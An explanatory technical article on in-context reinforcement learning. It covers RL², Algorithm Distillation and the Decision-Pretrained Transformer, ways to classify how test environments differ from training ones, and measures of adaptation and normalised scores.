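# Testing whether in-context reinforcement learners work in environments unlike their training

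## How a network can learn a task without changing its weights

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Ordinarily, an algorithm adjusts the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs, so that actions that led to reward become more probable. In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) keeps the weights fixed. The network gets better at a task because its input includes a growing record of its past actions in that task and the rewards that followed.

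*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) proposed the idea in the same month. The name "in-context reinforcement learning" came later, from *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The original motive was that ordinary training took so long. Duan and colleagues pointed out that an agent of the time needed nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master an Atari game, while a human player had needed two hours. They attributed most of the difference to prior knowledge, which the agent lacks when it starts a game. A network that had first practised on many related tasks might need only a few attempts at the next one.

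### Tasks, policies and returns

A *task* here means one environment with its own rules and rewards. Formally, it is a Markov decision process, which *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues) defines by six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a horizon and a distribution over starting states. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The horizon is the number of steps in an *episode*, after which the environment resets. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. The optimal policy has the highest expected return.

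One example is a small environment that Laskin and colleagues call Dark Room, and much of the later work uses some version of it. The room is a 9 by 9 grid, and one square is the goal. The agent starts each episode in the centre and has 20 steps. At each step it can move one square left, right, up or down, or stay put, and it receives a reward of 1 if it is on the goal and 0 otherwise. It observes only its own position, so it can locate the goal only from the rewards it receives.

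Each of the 81 possible goal squares defines a different task. The optimal policy for any one task is trivial (walk to the goal, then stay there), and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm will find it after enough episodes. But no policy that depends only on position can do well on all 81 tasks, because it behaves the same way wherever the goal is. To handle all the tasks, a single network needs another input that distinguishes them.

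That input is the *context*, the record of observations, actions and rewards that the network reads when it acts. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy as $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, C)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ given context $C$, with the weights $\theta$ held fixed. If the context is empty, the agent has to *explore*, choosing actions for the information they bring even when they may earn no reward. In Dark Room, the 20 moves in an episode reach at most 20 new squares, so even a perfect search pattern needs four episodes to check the whole room.

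A network must learn to use such a record sensibly during *pretraining*, the phase that sets its weights, on tasks from some training distribution. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) notes that by convention all tasks in one distribution share the same observation space and horizon, even where their rewards and transitions differ. The three pretraining procedures that matter most for what follows differ in what they train the network to do.

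### RL²: reward summed over several episodes

Duan and colleagues train the network by reinforcement learning, but they change the unit over which they count reward. Their procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw a task at random from the training distribution.
2. Let the network act in it for a fixed number of episodes, which together make up a *trial*. At every step the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward that followed and a flag for whether the episode has ended.
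3. Keep the network's internal memory from one episode to the next within the trial, and wipe it when the trial ends and a new task begins.
4. Adjust the weights, with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to raise the total discounted reward over the whole trial.

The last step, summing reward over a whole trial, matters most. If training rewarded each episode on its own, a detour that discovers the goal late in episode one would add little reward. Over a trial, the same detour increases the reward in every later episode, so training adjusts the weights to make the network search early and use what it finds afterwards. The network is *recurrent*, meaning it carries a set of internal activations from step to step, and these hold what it has learned about the present task. The method gets its name because a slow reinforcement learning algorithm sets the weights over many thousands of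 episodes, producing a fast one that runs in the activations.

Wang and colleagues arrived at nearly the same design and tested it on bandit problems, which have a single state and several levers that pay out with unknown probabilities. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs and changed nothing else, performance fell to chance, so the gain did depend on having the reward as an input.

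Duan and colleagues measured improvement between episodes in small 3D mazes whose layout and target location were hidden from the agent. They trained on 1,000 random mazes, with two episodes in each, and tested on 1,000 others. In the best training run, successful walks to the target averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. Over three more episodes, beyond the two used in training, the average gradually rose back to about 44, and the agent occasionally searched again for a target it had already found.

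Another of their results bears directly on later methods. On the hardest bandit setting, with 50 levers and 500 pulls, RL² collected an average of 438.9 units of reward, against 463.7 for the Gittins index, a strong hand-designed rule. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network simply to imitate the Gittins rule's recorded choices, and it matched the rule. The network could evidently represent a better learning procedure than the one it had acquired through reinforcement learning, and could learn that procedure by imitation.

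### Algorithm Distillation: imitating a learner

Laskin and colleagues built a general method on imitation. Algorithm Distillation (AD) begins with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the *source algorithm*, which they run separately on each of many training tasks. They save everything it does, from the early fumbling to the late competence. One such record is a *learning history*, and for Dark Room they collected 2,000 of them. They then train a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict each recorded action from what came before it. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

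$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

where $n$ runs over the learning histories and $t$ over the steps within one, $o_t$ is the current observation, $a_t$ is the action the source algorithm took, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history of observations, actions and rewards up to the step before. If the network gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.3.

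This formula scores the network only on how well it predicts the recorded actions, so the network gets no credit for choosing a better one. Rewards enter only as part of the history. In a learning history, the actions after a stretch of poor episodes are, on average, a little better than the ones before. To predict them accurately, the network has to infer from the history how good the source algorithm was at that point and what its next improvement looked like. When the trained network later acts in a new task, the history it reads is made of its own attempts. It then predicts and takes slightly better actions, which become part of the history for the next prediction.

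This only works if the history is long enough to show improvement. Within one 20-step episode, the source algorithm's policy barely changes, so a network that reads no further back can predict well by continuing whatever behaviour it finds there. It also loses the location of the goal once the episode in which the agent found it leaves the context. Laskin and colleagues tried different context lengths in their grid environments. Improvement first appeared when the context was roughly one episode long, which makes sense because at the start of an episode such a context still holds most of the previous one. Near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes.

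A long context is not sufficient either. In the main comparison, *expert distillation* uses the same network, loss and multi-episode context, but its training data contain only the behaviour of agents that have already mastered their task. In Dark Room, such an agent walks straight to the goal every time, so the data contain no examples of searching. At test time the network starts with an empty context and has to search. Its return stayed flat or fell. It did slightly better in a variant where the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, because the starting square there is random and the agent sometimes begins next to the key, where it can find it without searching.

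### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer: predicting the best action

Lee and colleagues also train a transformer by supervised learning, but the target is the right answer, where AD's target is a learner's next move. To make one training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), they

1. draw a task;
2. collect a set $D$ of interactions in it, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state;
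3. draw a separate *query state*;
4. label the query state with the optimal action for that task.

The network reads the query state, $s_{\text{query}}$, and the first $j$ interactions, $D_j$. Training minimises $-\log M_\theta(a^\star \mid s_{\text{query}}, D_j)$, summed over every $j$ up to the full set, where $M_\theta$ is the probability the network assigns to the optimal action, $a^\star$. Because $j$ varies, the network has to predict sensibly from a few interactions as well as from the full set.

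The interactions can come from an agent that does not learn. Lee and colleagues used an agent that moved at random in their version of Dark Room (10 by 10 squares, 100 steps, a start in the corner). They collected 1,000 records of its interactions for each of 80 training goals and kept the other 20 goals for testing. The labels came from a fixed rule of moving vertically to the goal's row, then horizontally to the goal.

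It is less obvious why a network trained only to name the best action would explore. The answer is in what it predicts when it has little to go on. Suppose every square is equally likely to hold the goal and the agent stands in its corner with an empty context. Ninety of the 100 squares lie in other rows, so under the labelling rule the best prediction is "up" with probability 0.90, "sideways" with 0.09 and "stay" with 0.01. An agent that samples its actions from these probabilities will try different things, and as evidence comes in the spread narrows. (Lee and colleagues connect this behaviour to a Bayesian method, posterior sampling.)

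This method requires knowing the optimal action in every pretraining task. That is easy in a grid but can be hard elsewhere, though Lee and colleagues found that in Dark Room, labels from agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, worked about as well as optimal ones.

### Who fills the context

A trained network can meet a new task in two ways. In *online deployment*, the context starts empty and the agent fills it by acting. In *offline deployment*, the agent is given a fixed record of another agent's interactions and has to use it to act well. (The same terms also describe pretraining, where RL² is online and AD offline, but here they refer to the test.) Exploration matters only online; offline, the agent has to get the most out of a record that may be poor. The random records in DPT's offline test had an average return of 1.1, but DPT used them to reach 61.5 on goals it had not met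 in training. The two kinds of deployment can also be mixed, as when Laskin and colleagues started AD with part of a recorded history and then let it continue on its own.

AD and DPT update their contexts slightly differently during online deployment. AD's context is a queue of the most recent steps, so it changes with every step. DPT adds an episode to its context only after the episode ends.

Two online episodes in the 9 by 9 room show how an agent can improve in context. Suppose the goal is three squares to the right of the centre and two up. In the first episode, the context contains nothing useful at the start. The agent goes four squares left, two up, and then right along that row, reaching the goal on step 13 and receiving a reward of 1. It stays there for the remaining seven steps, for a return of 8. The environment then puts it back in the centre. Its observation and weights are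 the same as at the start of the first episode, but the context now contains 20 steps, and every reward in them occurred on the same square. This time the agent goes three right and two up, reaches the goal on step 5, and ends with a return of 16, the maximum for this task. If the first episode had missed the goal, its record would still have helped by ruling out up to 21 squares.

An agent that does this for a goal square absent from pretraining has, in some sense, learned where the goal is. It is much harder to say how well the same procedure would work in environments unlike those in pretraining. Wang and colleagues stressed from the beginning that pretraining fits the learned procedure to the structure its tasks share, and that this fit makes it fast. Duan and colleagues took a network trained on 5 by 5 mazes and tested it in 9 by 9 ones, with four times as many steps per episode. Its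 second walk was still shorter on average than its first, 151.8 steps against 180.1, but it did at least as well the second time in only 71.4% of the large mazes, compared with 91.7% of the small ones. Moeini and colleagues describe the agents of that period as good mainly at tasks close to their training tasks. They say more recent agents can handle tasks further from training, and list the reason among the field's open problems. A larger maze is also a mild change. In other environments, the rewards could follow another rule, the actions could have different effects, or the record in the context could come from an agent that behaves unlike any in the pretraining data.

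## What "out of distribution" means when each example is an environment

In most of machine learning, an example is one item, such as a photograph, and a model generalises if it does well on items that were not in its training data. By contrast, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that much reinforcement learning research tested agents in exactly the same environment they were trained in. For an in-context learner, an example is a whole task, and what the agent observes depends partly on its own actions.

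Write $p_{\text{train}}$ for the training distribution and $p_{\text{test}}$ for the distribution that supplies the test tasks. Generalisation is then the expected return under the second:

$$J_n = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{\text{test}}}\left[G_\tau(\pi_\theta, C_n)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a task, and $G_\tau$ is the return the network earns in it once its context $C_n$ holds $n$ episodes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, give a definition of this general form, with the time the agent spends in the test environment as an explicit quantity. Kirk and colleagues allow no data from the test tasks at all, but their ways of sorting test tasks carry over, because they describe the tasks and not what the agent does there. (Both surveys use the word "context" for the hidden settings that distinguish one task from another, which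 are *environment parameters* here.)

Expected return can be misleading when the training and test distributions differ, because the best possible return may differ too. In the 9 by 9 Dark Room, a goal next to the centre allows a return of 20 and a goal in the corner only 13, so an agent's return could drop from 20 to 13 even if it acts optimally in both cases. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, therefore measure the *optimality gap*, the average shortfall from the optimal return. Where they do not know the optimum, they estimate it by training a separate agent on each task. Subtracting test performance from training performance is cruder and can mislead badly, because, as Kirk and colleagues note, an agent that acts at random in both settings gets a perfect score of zero.

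### Four relations between training and test tasks

The mildest test uses a *fresh draw* from the training distribution. For example, goal squares might be drawn uniformly from a 10 by 10 room in both pretraining and testing. The standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels are generated from a numerical seed, is also of this kind. An agent trains on 200 levels and then plays levels from the full distribution. The 1,000 new mazes in the RL² experiments were fresh draws too. The test is not trivial, since the agent may never have seen the exact task, and Xu and colleagues observe that it gets harder with fewer training tasks.

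A held-out test can be defined in two ways. *Explore-Go* (2024) requires the training and test tasks to come from one distribution, while *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a typical test as one on tasks absent from training. Neither condition implies the other, because two independent draws from 100 squares can give the same goal, and tasks absent from training can come from any distribution. A random split of the squares into 80 for training and 20 for testing meets both conditions. It is sensible to count the 20 as fresh draws from the training distribution, even though the agent could not have met them while practising on the 80, because the random split could just as easily have chosen them for training.

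*Density shift* keeps the same possible tasks and changes how often each one occurs. Suppose the goal is in the left half of the room 90% of the time in pretraining and in the right half 90% of the time at test. (A bandit whose odd-numbered levers usually pay best in training, and whose even-numbered ones usually do at test, is another case.) An agent that has learned to search the left half first will now usually waste its early steps. But pretraining could have given it any of these goals, and this limits the damage. Each square on the right is 9 times as probable at test as it was in training, no square has a higher ratio, and the shortfall on a task is never negative. So

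$$\text{gap}_{\text{test}} \le K \cdot \text{gap}_{\text{train}}, \qquad K = \max_\tau \frac{p_{\text{test}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{train}}(\tau)} = 9$$

where each gap is an average over the whole of its distribution. An agent that falls short by 1 on average in training falls short by at most 9 at test, and it does that badly only if all its failures were on right-hand goals to begin with.

This reasoning fails under *support shift*, because $K$ is infinite. For example, every pretraining goal might be in the left half of the room and every test goal in the right half, or pretraining goals might be near the centre and test goals near the walls. Pretraining performance then guarantees nothing about test performance. If pretraining never required a search of the right half, a network that searches there after exhausting the left half could have the same training score as one that stays in the left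 half for ever.

In a *structural shift*, the test task does not fit the description that the training tasks share. It might add inner walls to the room, add a sixth action that picks up a key, or have episodes of 500 steps. The usual formalism cannot express the larger changes of this kind. *CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021) assumes that all tasks have the same states and actions, and lets only the transitions and rewards vary. If a test task has six actions and the network has five outputs, the experimenter must decide how to connect the two before measuring anything.

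These four relations don't specify which part of the environment differs. Xu and colleagues sort tests by whether observations, starting states, dynamics or rewards vary, and most of the papers they tabulated varied the dynamics. CARL, the library of adjustable environments from the 2021 paper, also mostly varies the dynamics. By the following year it had 145 adjustable parameters, of which 99% affected the dynamics and 4% the reward. Experiments on in-context learners often vary the reward instead. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used four environments: Dark Room, a 3D room with four coloured boxes, a robot hand that reaches for a point, and a simulated robot that runs at a set speed. In all four, the tasks differ in their target, and therefore in their reward. Good results on unseen targets are weak evidence that a learner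 can handle unseen dynamics, such as a change in friction.

### When the task or the record changes

So far we have assumed that the task stays fixed throughout the test. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey work on tasks that change during the test. They model the test as a sequence of decision processes in which at least one component (the rewards, the transitions, the meaning of an action) changes while the agent is still accumulating its record. They classify these changes by what changes, how it changes (suddenly, gradually, or with old conditions returning), and how much of the change the agent can observe.

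Suppose the goal in Dark Room moves from one square to another after the tenth episode, and both squares were common training goals. Each half of the test is ordinary on its own, but together they can produce a record in which the same square gives a reward of 1 and later 0. Such a record had probability zero in pretraining, because in every training task a square that gave a reward once always gave it. Pretraining therefore did not determine how the network should respond, and it may keep returning to the old square. How long this problem lasts depends on the context as well as the network. If the context is a queue that holds four episodes, the old rewards are gone four episodes after the move, regardless of how the network responds to them.

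In a fixed task, a longer record normally gives the agent more evidence. Run and Ding replace this assumption with a notion of *validity*. An item in the context is valid at a given moment if the agent decides better with it than without it, and they measure how much it helps by the difference in expected value. An old item may still be valid, since the goal may move back. They argue that average return on held-out tasks cannot establish that an agent copes with change, and they want tests to report how fast it recovers after a shift and how sensitive it is to stale evidence.

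*Context shift* is separate from the four relations above, although Run and Ding count a change in the behaviour behind the data among their sources of non-stationarity. The network's input depends on the task $\tau$ and the record $C$ it reads in that task, so its probability factors as $p(\tau)\,p(C \mid \tau)$. The four relations concern the first factor. In context shift, the second factor changes because whoever produced the record behaved differently. For example, an agent pretrained on the records of a random walker might face a goal it has practised on many times, but with a record from an expert who walked straight to it. If the agent fails, that is not evidence that it cannot handle new tasks, because the task was familiar.

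### Between, beyond and in new combinations

For environment parameters that are numbers, *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a test *interpolation* if all test values fall within the limits of the training values, and *extrapolation* if all of them fall outside. Interpolation can still be out of distribution. If the training goals are in columns 1 to 3 and 8 to 10 of the room, a goal in column 5 is an interpolation even though the training distribution could never produce it.

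With two or more parameters, a test can also combine values that the agent has seen only separately. Xu and colleagues describe training on $(a_0, b_0)$, $(a_0, b_1)$ and $(a_1, b_0)$, then testing on $(a_1, b_1)$. They class this as out of distribution, although each value appears in training. Kirk and colleagues borrow two related terms from research on language: *systematicity* for recombining known parts, and *productivity* for going beyond the lengths seen in training.

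Benjamins and colleagues (2022) built on these ideas, following earlier proposals by Kirk and colleagues, to create a protocol with three modes. The protocol varies two parameters, so every task is a point in a plane. In mode A, both parameters vary over broad ranges, and the training tasks fill a rectangle. In mode B, one parameter can vary widely only while the other stays in a narrow band, and mode C shrinks that band to a single value. The training region in modes B and C is not convex, so a straight line between two training tasks can pass through pairs of values that never occurred together. Points outside the training region but within its overall outline test new combinations, and points beyond the outline test extrapolation.

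Benjamins and colleagues applied the protocol to CartPole, a simple control problem in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They varied the pole's length and the interval between control updates. They trained C51, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, for 100,000 steps with 10 random seeds, both with and without the environment parameters in its observations. In mode A, both versions did fairly well inside the training region and in fairly large areas beyond it. Long intervals combined with extreme pole lengths were hardest. Seeing the parameters helped most at long intervals in mode C, the narrowest training set, although they had expected a wider training set to help the agent generalize further. When they varied gravity instead of the interval, the version without the parameters did much better. They concluded that neither version reliably handled new combinations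 of parameters, let alone extrapolation.

Those results are from 2022, and the agents did not learn in context. An agent that reads its own record could in principle estimate the pole's length from the way it swings. The results are of historical interest, and they also show how much a single score can hide, since the same agent succeeded or failed depending on which region of the plane the test task came from.

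### How new is an unseen goal?

Dong and colleagues kept DPT's split of the Dark Room goals, 80 for training and 20 "unseen". How far is an unseen goal from the training goals? Take a held-out goal that is not against a wall. Among the other 99 squares, 19 are also held out. If the split is random, the probability that all four of its neighbours are among those 19 is

$$\frac{19 \cdot 18 \cdot 17 \cdot 16}{99 \cdot 98 \cdot 97 \cdot 96} \approx 0.001$$

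or about 0.1%. On average 3.2 of the four neighbours are training goals. Squares along a wall have three neighbours and corners have two, so isolation is a little likelier there (0.6% and 3.5%). Over the whole room, a random split leaves on average 0.08 of its 20 test goals without a trained neighbour, which is one such goal in about twelve splits. In practice, "unseen goal" nearly always means a goal beside a trained one.

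The same is largely true of the running robot. Dong and colleagues sample 40 target speeds uniformly between 0 and 3 and train on 35 of them. If the 40 speeds are independent draws, a given test speed has a 94% chance (34/36) of falling between two training speeds, and it lies on average about 0.04 from the nearest one.

The tests still have some value. Dark Room gives no reward for a near miss, so an agent that had only memorised 80 goals would stop on a neighbouring square and collect 0. To do well, it has to respond to the reward at its actual location. But these splits barely test whether it would search or settle in a region that contained no goals during pretraining.

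### Hard cases

Real changes can be hard to classify under the four relations. Suppose the controls in Dark Room are rewired so that "up" moves the agent left and "left" moves it down. The five actions allow 120 such labellings. If pretraining used only the standard one, each of the other 119 is at least a support shift, and could arguably be called structural because the rules of movement have changed. If pretraining drew labellings at random, a new one is a fresh draw. A version of DPT was pretrained on random labellings, with the goal fixed in a corner, and it matched the optimal policy on 20 held-out labellings when given 100 steps of recorded interaction. That result does not carry over to a network pretrained with only one set of controls.

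It is unclear which part of the environment a relabelling changes. If "left" and "right" are swapped in an empty symmetrical room, the result is identical to an ordinary room seen in a mirror. An observer can describe this as a change in dynamics or in observations, and the agent's experience is the same either way.

A larger room is also hard to classify. A room with 13 squares to a side is a structural change in that positions such as "row 12" are new inputs. If side length is treated as an environment parameter, the same room is an extrapolation along one axis. If pretraining had included rooms from 5 to 15 squares wide, it would be a fresh draw from the training distribution. The RL² test in larger mazes has this ambiguity, and its longer episodes complicate it further.

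Reversing the reward, so that one square gives −1 and the rest give 0, changes only its sign. But a network pretrained in the ordinary room might have learned to return to wherever the reward was *highest*, or to wherever it was *not zero*. Both rules fit the pretraining data perfectly, but in the reversed room the first leads the agent to avoid the −1 square and the second leads it to return there. An agent can also pass this test by accident, because standing still earns 0, the best possible return, unless it starts on the −1 square.

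In the first two cases, the answer depended more on what had varied in pretraining than on the test task. A label such as "new dynamics" or "larger maps" is therefore incomplete without a description of the training distribution.

### Is there a distance between tasks?

The difference between environment parameters is a poor substitute for the categories as a measure of how far a test task lies from the training tasks, because it depends on how someone chose to write the parameters down. If the squares of the 10 by 10 room are numbered from 1 to 100, row by row, squares 10 and 11 have consecutive numbers but are at opposite walls. In Procgen the only parameter is the seed, which, as Benjamins and colleagues (2022) remark, carries no information about the level it produces. Seed 5 is therefore no nearer to seed 4 than seed 4,000 is, and "interpolation" between seeds has no meaning.

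For physical parameters, the size of a change predicts its difficulty only slightly better. Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent on Pendulum, a standard swing-up problem, with default settings and then scaled one setting at a time from 0.1 to 2.2 times its default. Changing the range of starting angles made almost no difference. The agent struggled when the speed limit was below 0.7 times its default, but the difficulty disappeared abruptly above that point. With length, the difficulty rose gradually towards both extremes. Two large changes can also cancel out. The motion of a freely swinging pendulum depends on gravity and length only through their ratio, so doubling both leaves the motion unchanged even though the parameters are far from their defaults. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that something similar explains their odd CartPole result with gravity.

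We can also measure the distance between two tasks without coordinates, by how much return the optimal policy for one loses when run in the other. In the earlier two-episode example, the goal was three squares right of the centre and two up, and the best return was 16. The optimal policy for an adjacent square collects at most 1 as it passes over the goal, so it loses at least 15. The policy for the opposite corner loses all 16. By this measure, nearly every pair of goals is about equally far apart, and the held-out goals that looked close to the training goals in the last calculation are almost as far from them as possible.

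Neither answer seems wrong. Which one predicts success depends on the network. For example, neighbouring squares look alike if the network receives its position as two coordinates, but not if it has a separate input for each square. One could instead measure distance inside the trained network, by comparing its activations on two tasks, but this would count tasks as close whenever the network failed to distinguish them, so the measure would reproduce the network's own errors.

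If no measure is neutral, some of these terms are still more usable than others. Density shift and support shift keep their meaning once people agree on what the training distribution was, because whether that distribution could produce a task does not depend on how the tasks are numbered. But these terms are crude. A target speed of 3.01 after training on speeds from 0 to 3 is a support shift, yet it is almost certainly a milder test than many density shifts. Interpolation and extrapolation need a stated parameter with a meaningful order. "Generalises better" has no definite meaning on its own. Kirk and colleagues make this point by analogy with the "no free lunch" theorem, arguing that across so broad a class of problems, a method that improves generalisation in some settings could harm it in others.

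Researchers can still move one named parameter away from its training range in steps and record where performance begins to fall, which is why Benjamins and colleagues prefer explicit parameters to seeds. Two agents can then be compared if they are tested on the same steps, but not if one copes with a pole twice as long and the other with doubled gravity. Even results on a single parameter may not be comparable, since the 2021 paper on CARL found that different publications had tested "unseen" pole lengths from different ranges.

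## Telling learning during the test from skill brought to it

An agent can earn a high return in an unfamiliar environment either by learning how the environment works or by arriving with a policy that happens to suit it. Because the return alone doesn't distinguish the two, experimenters follow the agent over several episodes and run controls that withhold something that learning would require.

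### Success without learning

A policy that ignores its record can still succeed on a new task if every task rewards roughly the same behaviour. If the target speeds for a simulated running robot all lie between 2.9 and 3.0, a robot that always runs at 2.95 will do well on any of them. The current observation may also reveal the task. If the goal square in Dark Room were lit, an agent could see it and walk there without remembering anything, even if it had never practised on that goal. The agent would have generalised usefully without learning anything during the test.

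In *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) studied the same problem in supervised learning. In one of their examples, a network receives a few labelled images of an object and must predict how far the object is rotated from its standard pose in a new image. Each object is a separate task. With few training objects, the network can store every standard pose in its weights and recognise the object from the new image, so it never needs the labelled ones. It then fails on an unfamiliar object, whose standard pose it could have learned only from the labelled images.

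They define the complete form of this failure with *conditional mutual information*. $I(X; Y \mid Z)$ is the average amount by which knowing $Y$ improves the prediction of $X$ for someone who already knows $Z$. In the notation used here for agents, their condition becomes

$$I(a; C \mid s, \theta) = 0$$

which means that, given the state and the weights, the record $C$ makes no difference to the action. This is harmless if the record holds nothing useful, and a problem if the best action depends on it.

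They call training tasks that rule out this shortcut *mutually exclusive*, meaning that no single function can solve them all without the task's own data. Laskin and colleagues similarly chose environments whose tasks an agent could not solve zero-shot or easily infer from an observation. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) goes further with a benchmark in which a hidden factor of +1 or −1 reverses the effect of the agent's actions. A push that steadies the system under one sign destabilizes it under the other, so a fixed policy typically can't work under both.

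### Five measures of one learning curve

Let the test last $N$ episodes, and let $J_n$ be the expected return in an episode that begins with $n$ earlier episodes in the context. The *adaptation curve* is the sequence $J_0, J_1, \dots, J_{N-1}$, and the common measures all summarise it.

- *Zero-shot return* is the reward earned before the context holds any information about the task. Experimenters usually approximate it by $J_0$.
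- *Final return* is $J_{N-1}$.
- *Adaptation gain* is $J_{N-1} - J_0$.
- *Area under the adaptation curve* is $\sum_n J_n$, or the same sum divided by $N$.
- *Cumulative regret* is $\sum_n (J^\star - J_n)$, where $J^\star$ is the optimal return per episode.

The approximation in the first measure can be poor. In the earlier two-episode example, the agent stayed on the goal only because it had just received a reward there, so most of its first-episode return of 8 came from learning. Some papers stretch the term "zero-shot" further. *Meta-DT* (2024) applies it to an agent that has no demonstration to read but still infers the task from its own recent steps. Removing the demonstration reduced that agent's return by about 5% and the returns of most rival methods by 20% to 35%. These drops show how much the agents relied on demonstrations, but little about what they could do with no information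 at all.

Cumulative regret equals $N J^\star$ minus the area, so the two measures rank agents the same way on the same tasks. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) uses regret over several episodes, and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes scoring by total return over the first $k$ attempts, which is the area. Unlike final return, both measures count the reward an agent loses while exploring. For example, an agent that searches for nine episodes and then performs perfectly in the tenth has an ideal final return but a small area.

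Final return also depends on when the experimenter stops the test. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for two frozen policies for simulated robots, Car and Point, whose training contexts had covered about 20 episodes. Car's return fell from 0.911 at episode 20 to 0.039 at episode 50, and Point's fell from 0.642 at episode 20 to 0.339 at episode 100, with the input window kept at its training length throughout. A test that ended at episode 20 would have missed both declines. A short test can also underrate an agent trained on more varied tasks, which may adapt more slowly but end with a higher return.

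### From 60 to 62, and from 10 to 55

Two hypothetical agents attempt a task where the optimal return is 100 per episode. Over ten episodes, agent A improves in equal steps from 60 to 62, and agent B from 10 to 55.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot return | 60 | 10 | A |
| Final return | 62 | 55 | A |
| Area, as a mean per episode | 61 | 32.5 | A |
| Cumulative regret | 390 | 675 | A |
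| Adaptation gain | 2 | 45 | B |

A is the better choice for getting the task done because its return is higher in every episode. But only B shows evidence of learning during the test, since A's return was nearly as high at the start as at the end, and its 2-point improvement could easily be noise.

The gain is also an imperfect measure because it depends on how much room the agent had to improve. With an optimum of 100, A closed 5% of its initial gap and B closed 50%. If the optimum were 62, A would have closed all of its gap and B 87%. Equal gains also aren't equally hard to achieve. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) criticises normalised scores for treating equal gains as equally hard, when in many games the score does not rise evenly as an agent improves. A's 2 points might be harder to earn than B's 45.

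A bad start also inflates the gain, so an agent that stood still for one episode and then played normally would look like a fast learner. Hoppmann and Scholz describe a milder case in PEARL, a method that infers a summary of the task from sampled experience. They report that PEARL always needs two exploratory episodes before it performs comparatively well, and that on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, it solves nothing until the third episode. They take this as a sign of both quick adaptation and poor zero-shot performance.

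*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares two agents. The first, AdA, trained on tasks that allowed between one and six attempts. The second trained only on tasks with a single attempt, so it could not gain by sacrificing its first attempt for later ones. AdA's first-attempt score matched the second agent's, and with more attempts its score rose on over 80% of the test tasks, so its gain didn't come from doing worse on the first attempt.

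### What the score is divided by

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so researchers usually report a *normalised score*:

$$z = \frac{G_{\text{agent}} - G_{\text{random}}}{G_{\text{reference}} - G_{\text{random}}}$$

An agent that acts at random scores 0 and one that equals the reference scores 1. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which proposed Atari games as a test for general agents, gives the same formula but allows any two scores as the limits. The reference differs between studies, so a score of 1 means something different in each. Laskin and colleagues used UCB, a standard rule for bandit problems, as the reference in their bandit experiment. *ANO* (2026) uses human players for Atari games and a reinforcement learning algorithm called TD3 for simulated robots. AdA is compared with a copy of itself that was trained further on the test tasks.

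On a single task, the choice of reference cannot change a ranking, because it rescales every agent's score in the same way. But in an average over several tasks it determines how much each task counts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) gives the Atari scores of two agents, MuZero and Dreamer, together with those of an experienced human gamer and the human world record. (Both agents learn by changing their weights, but the arithmetic is the same for in-context learners.) These are the normalised scores for two of the games:

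| Game | Reference | MuZero | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | Gamer | 81.8 | 49.6 |
| Chopper Command | Gamer | 1.2 | 121.9 |
| **Average** | Gamer | 41.5 | **85.8** |
| Assault | Record | 5.05 | 3.06 |
| Chopper Command | Record | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| **Average** | Record | **2.53** | 1.93 |

On Chopper Command and Assault together, Dreamer's mean score is twice the other agent's when scores are normalised by the gamer's, but lower when they are normalised by the record. Switching from the gamer to the record divides normalised scores by 152 on Chopper Command and by only 16 on Assault. If scores above the record count as 1, Dreamer is ahead again, 0.90 to 0.50. Over the whole set of games, the two agents' order on the mean score happens to be the same under both references, but the choice of reference can still greatly change how strong an agent looks. PPO, the third agent in the comparison,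 averages 892% of the gamer's score and 21% of the record. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) had already reported results against both references.

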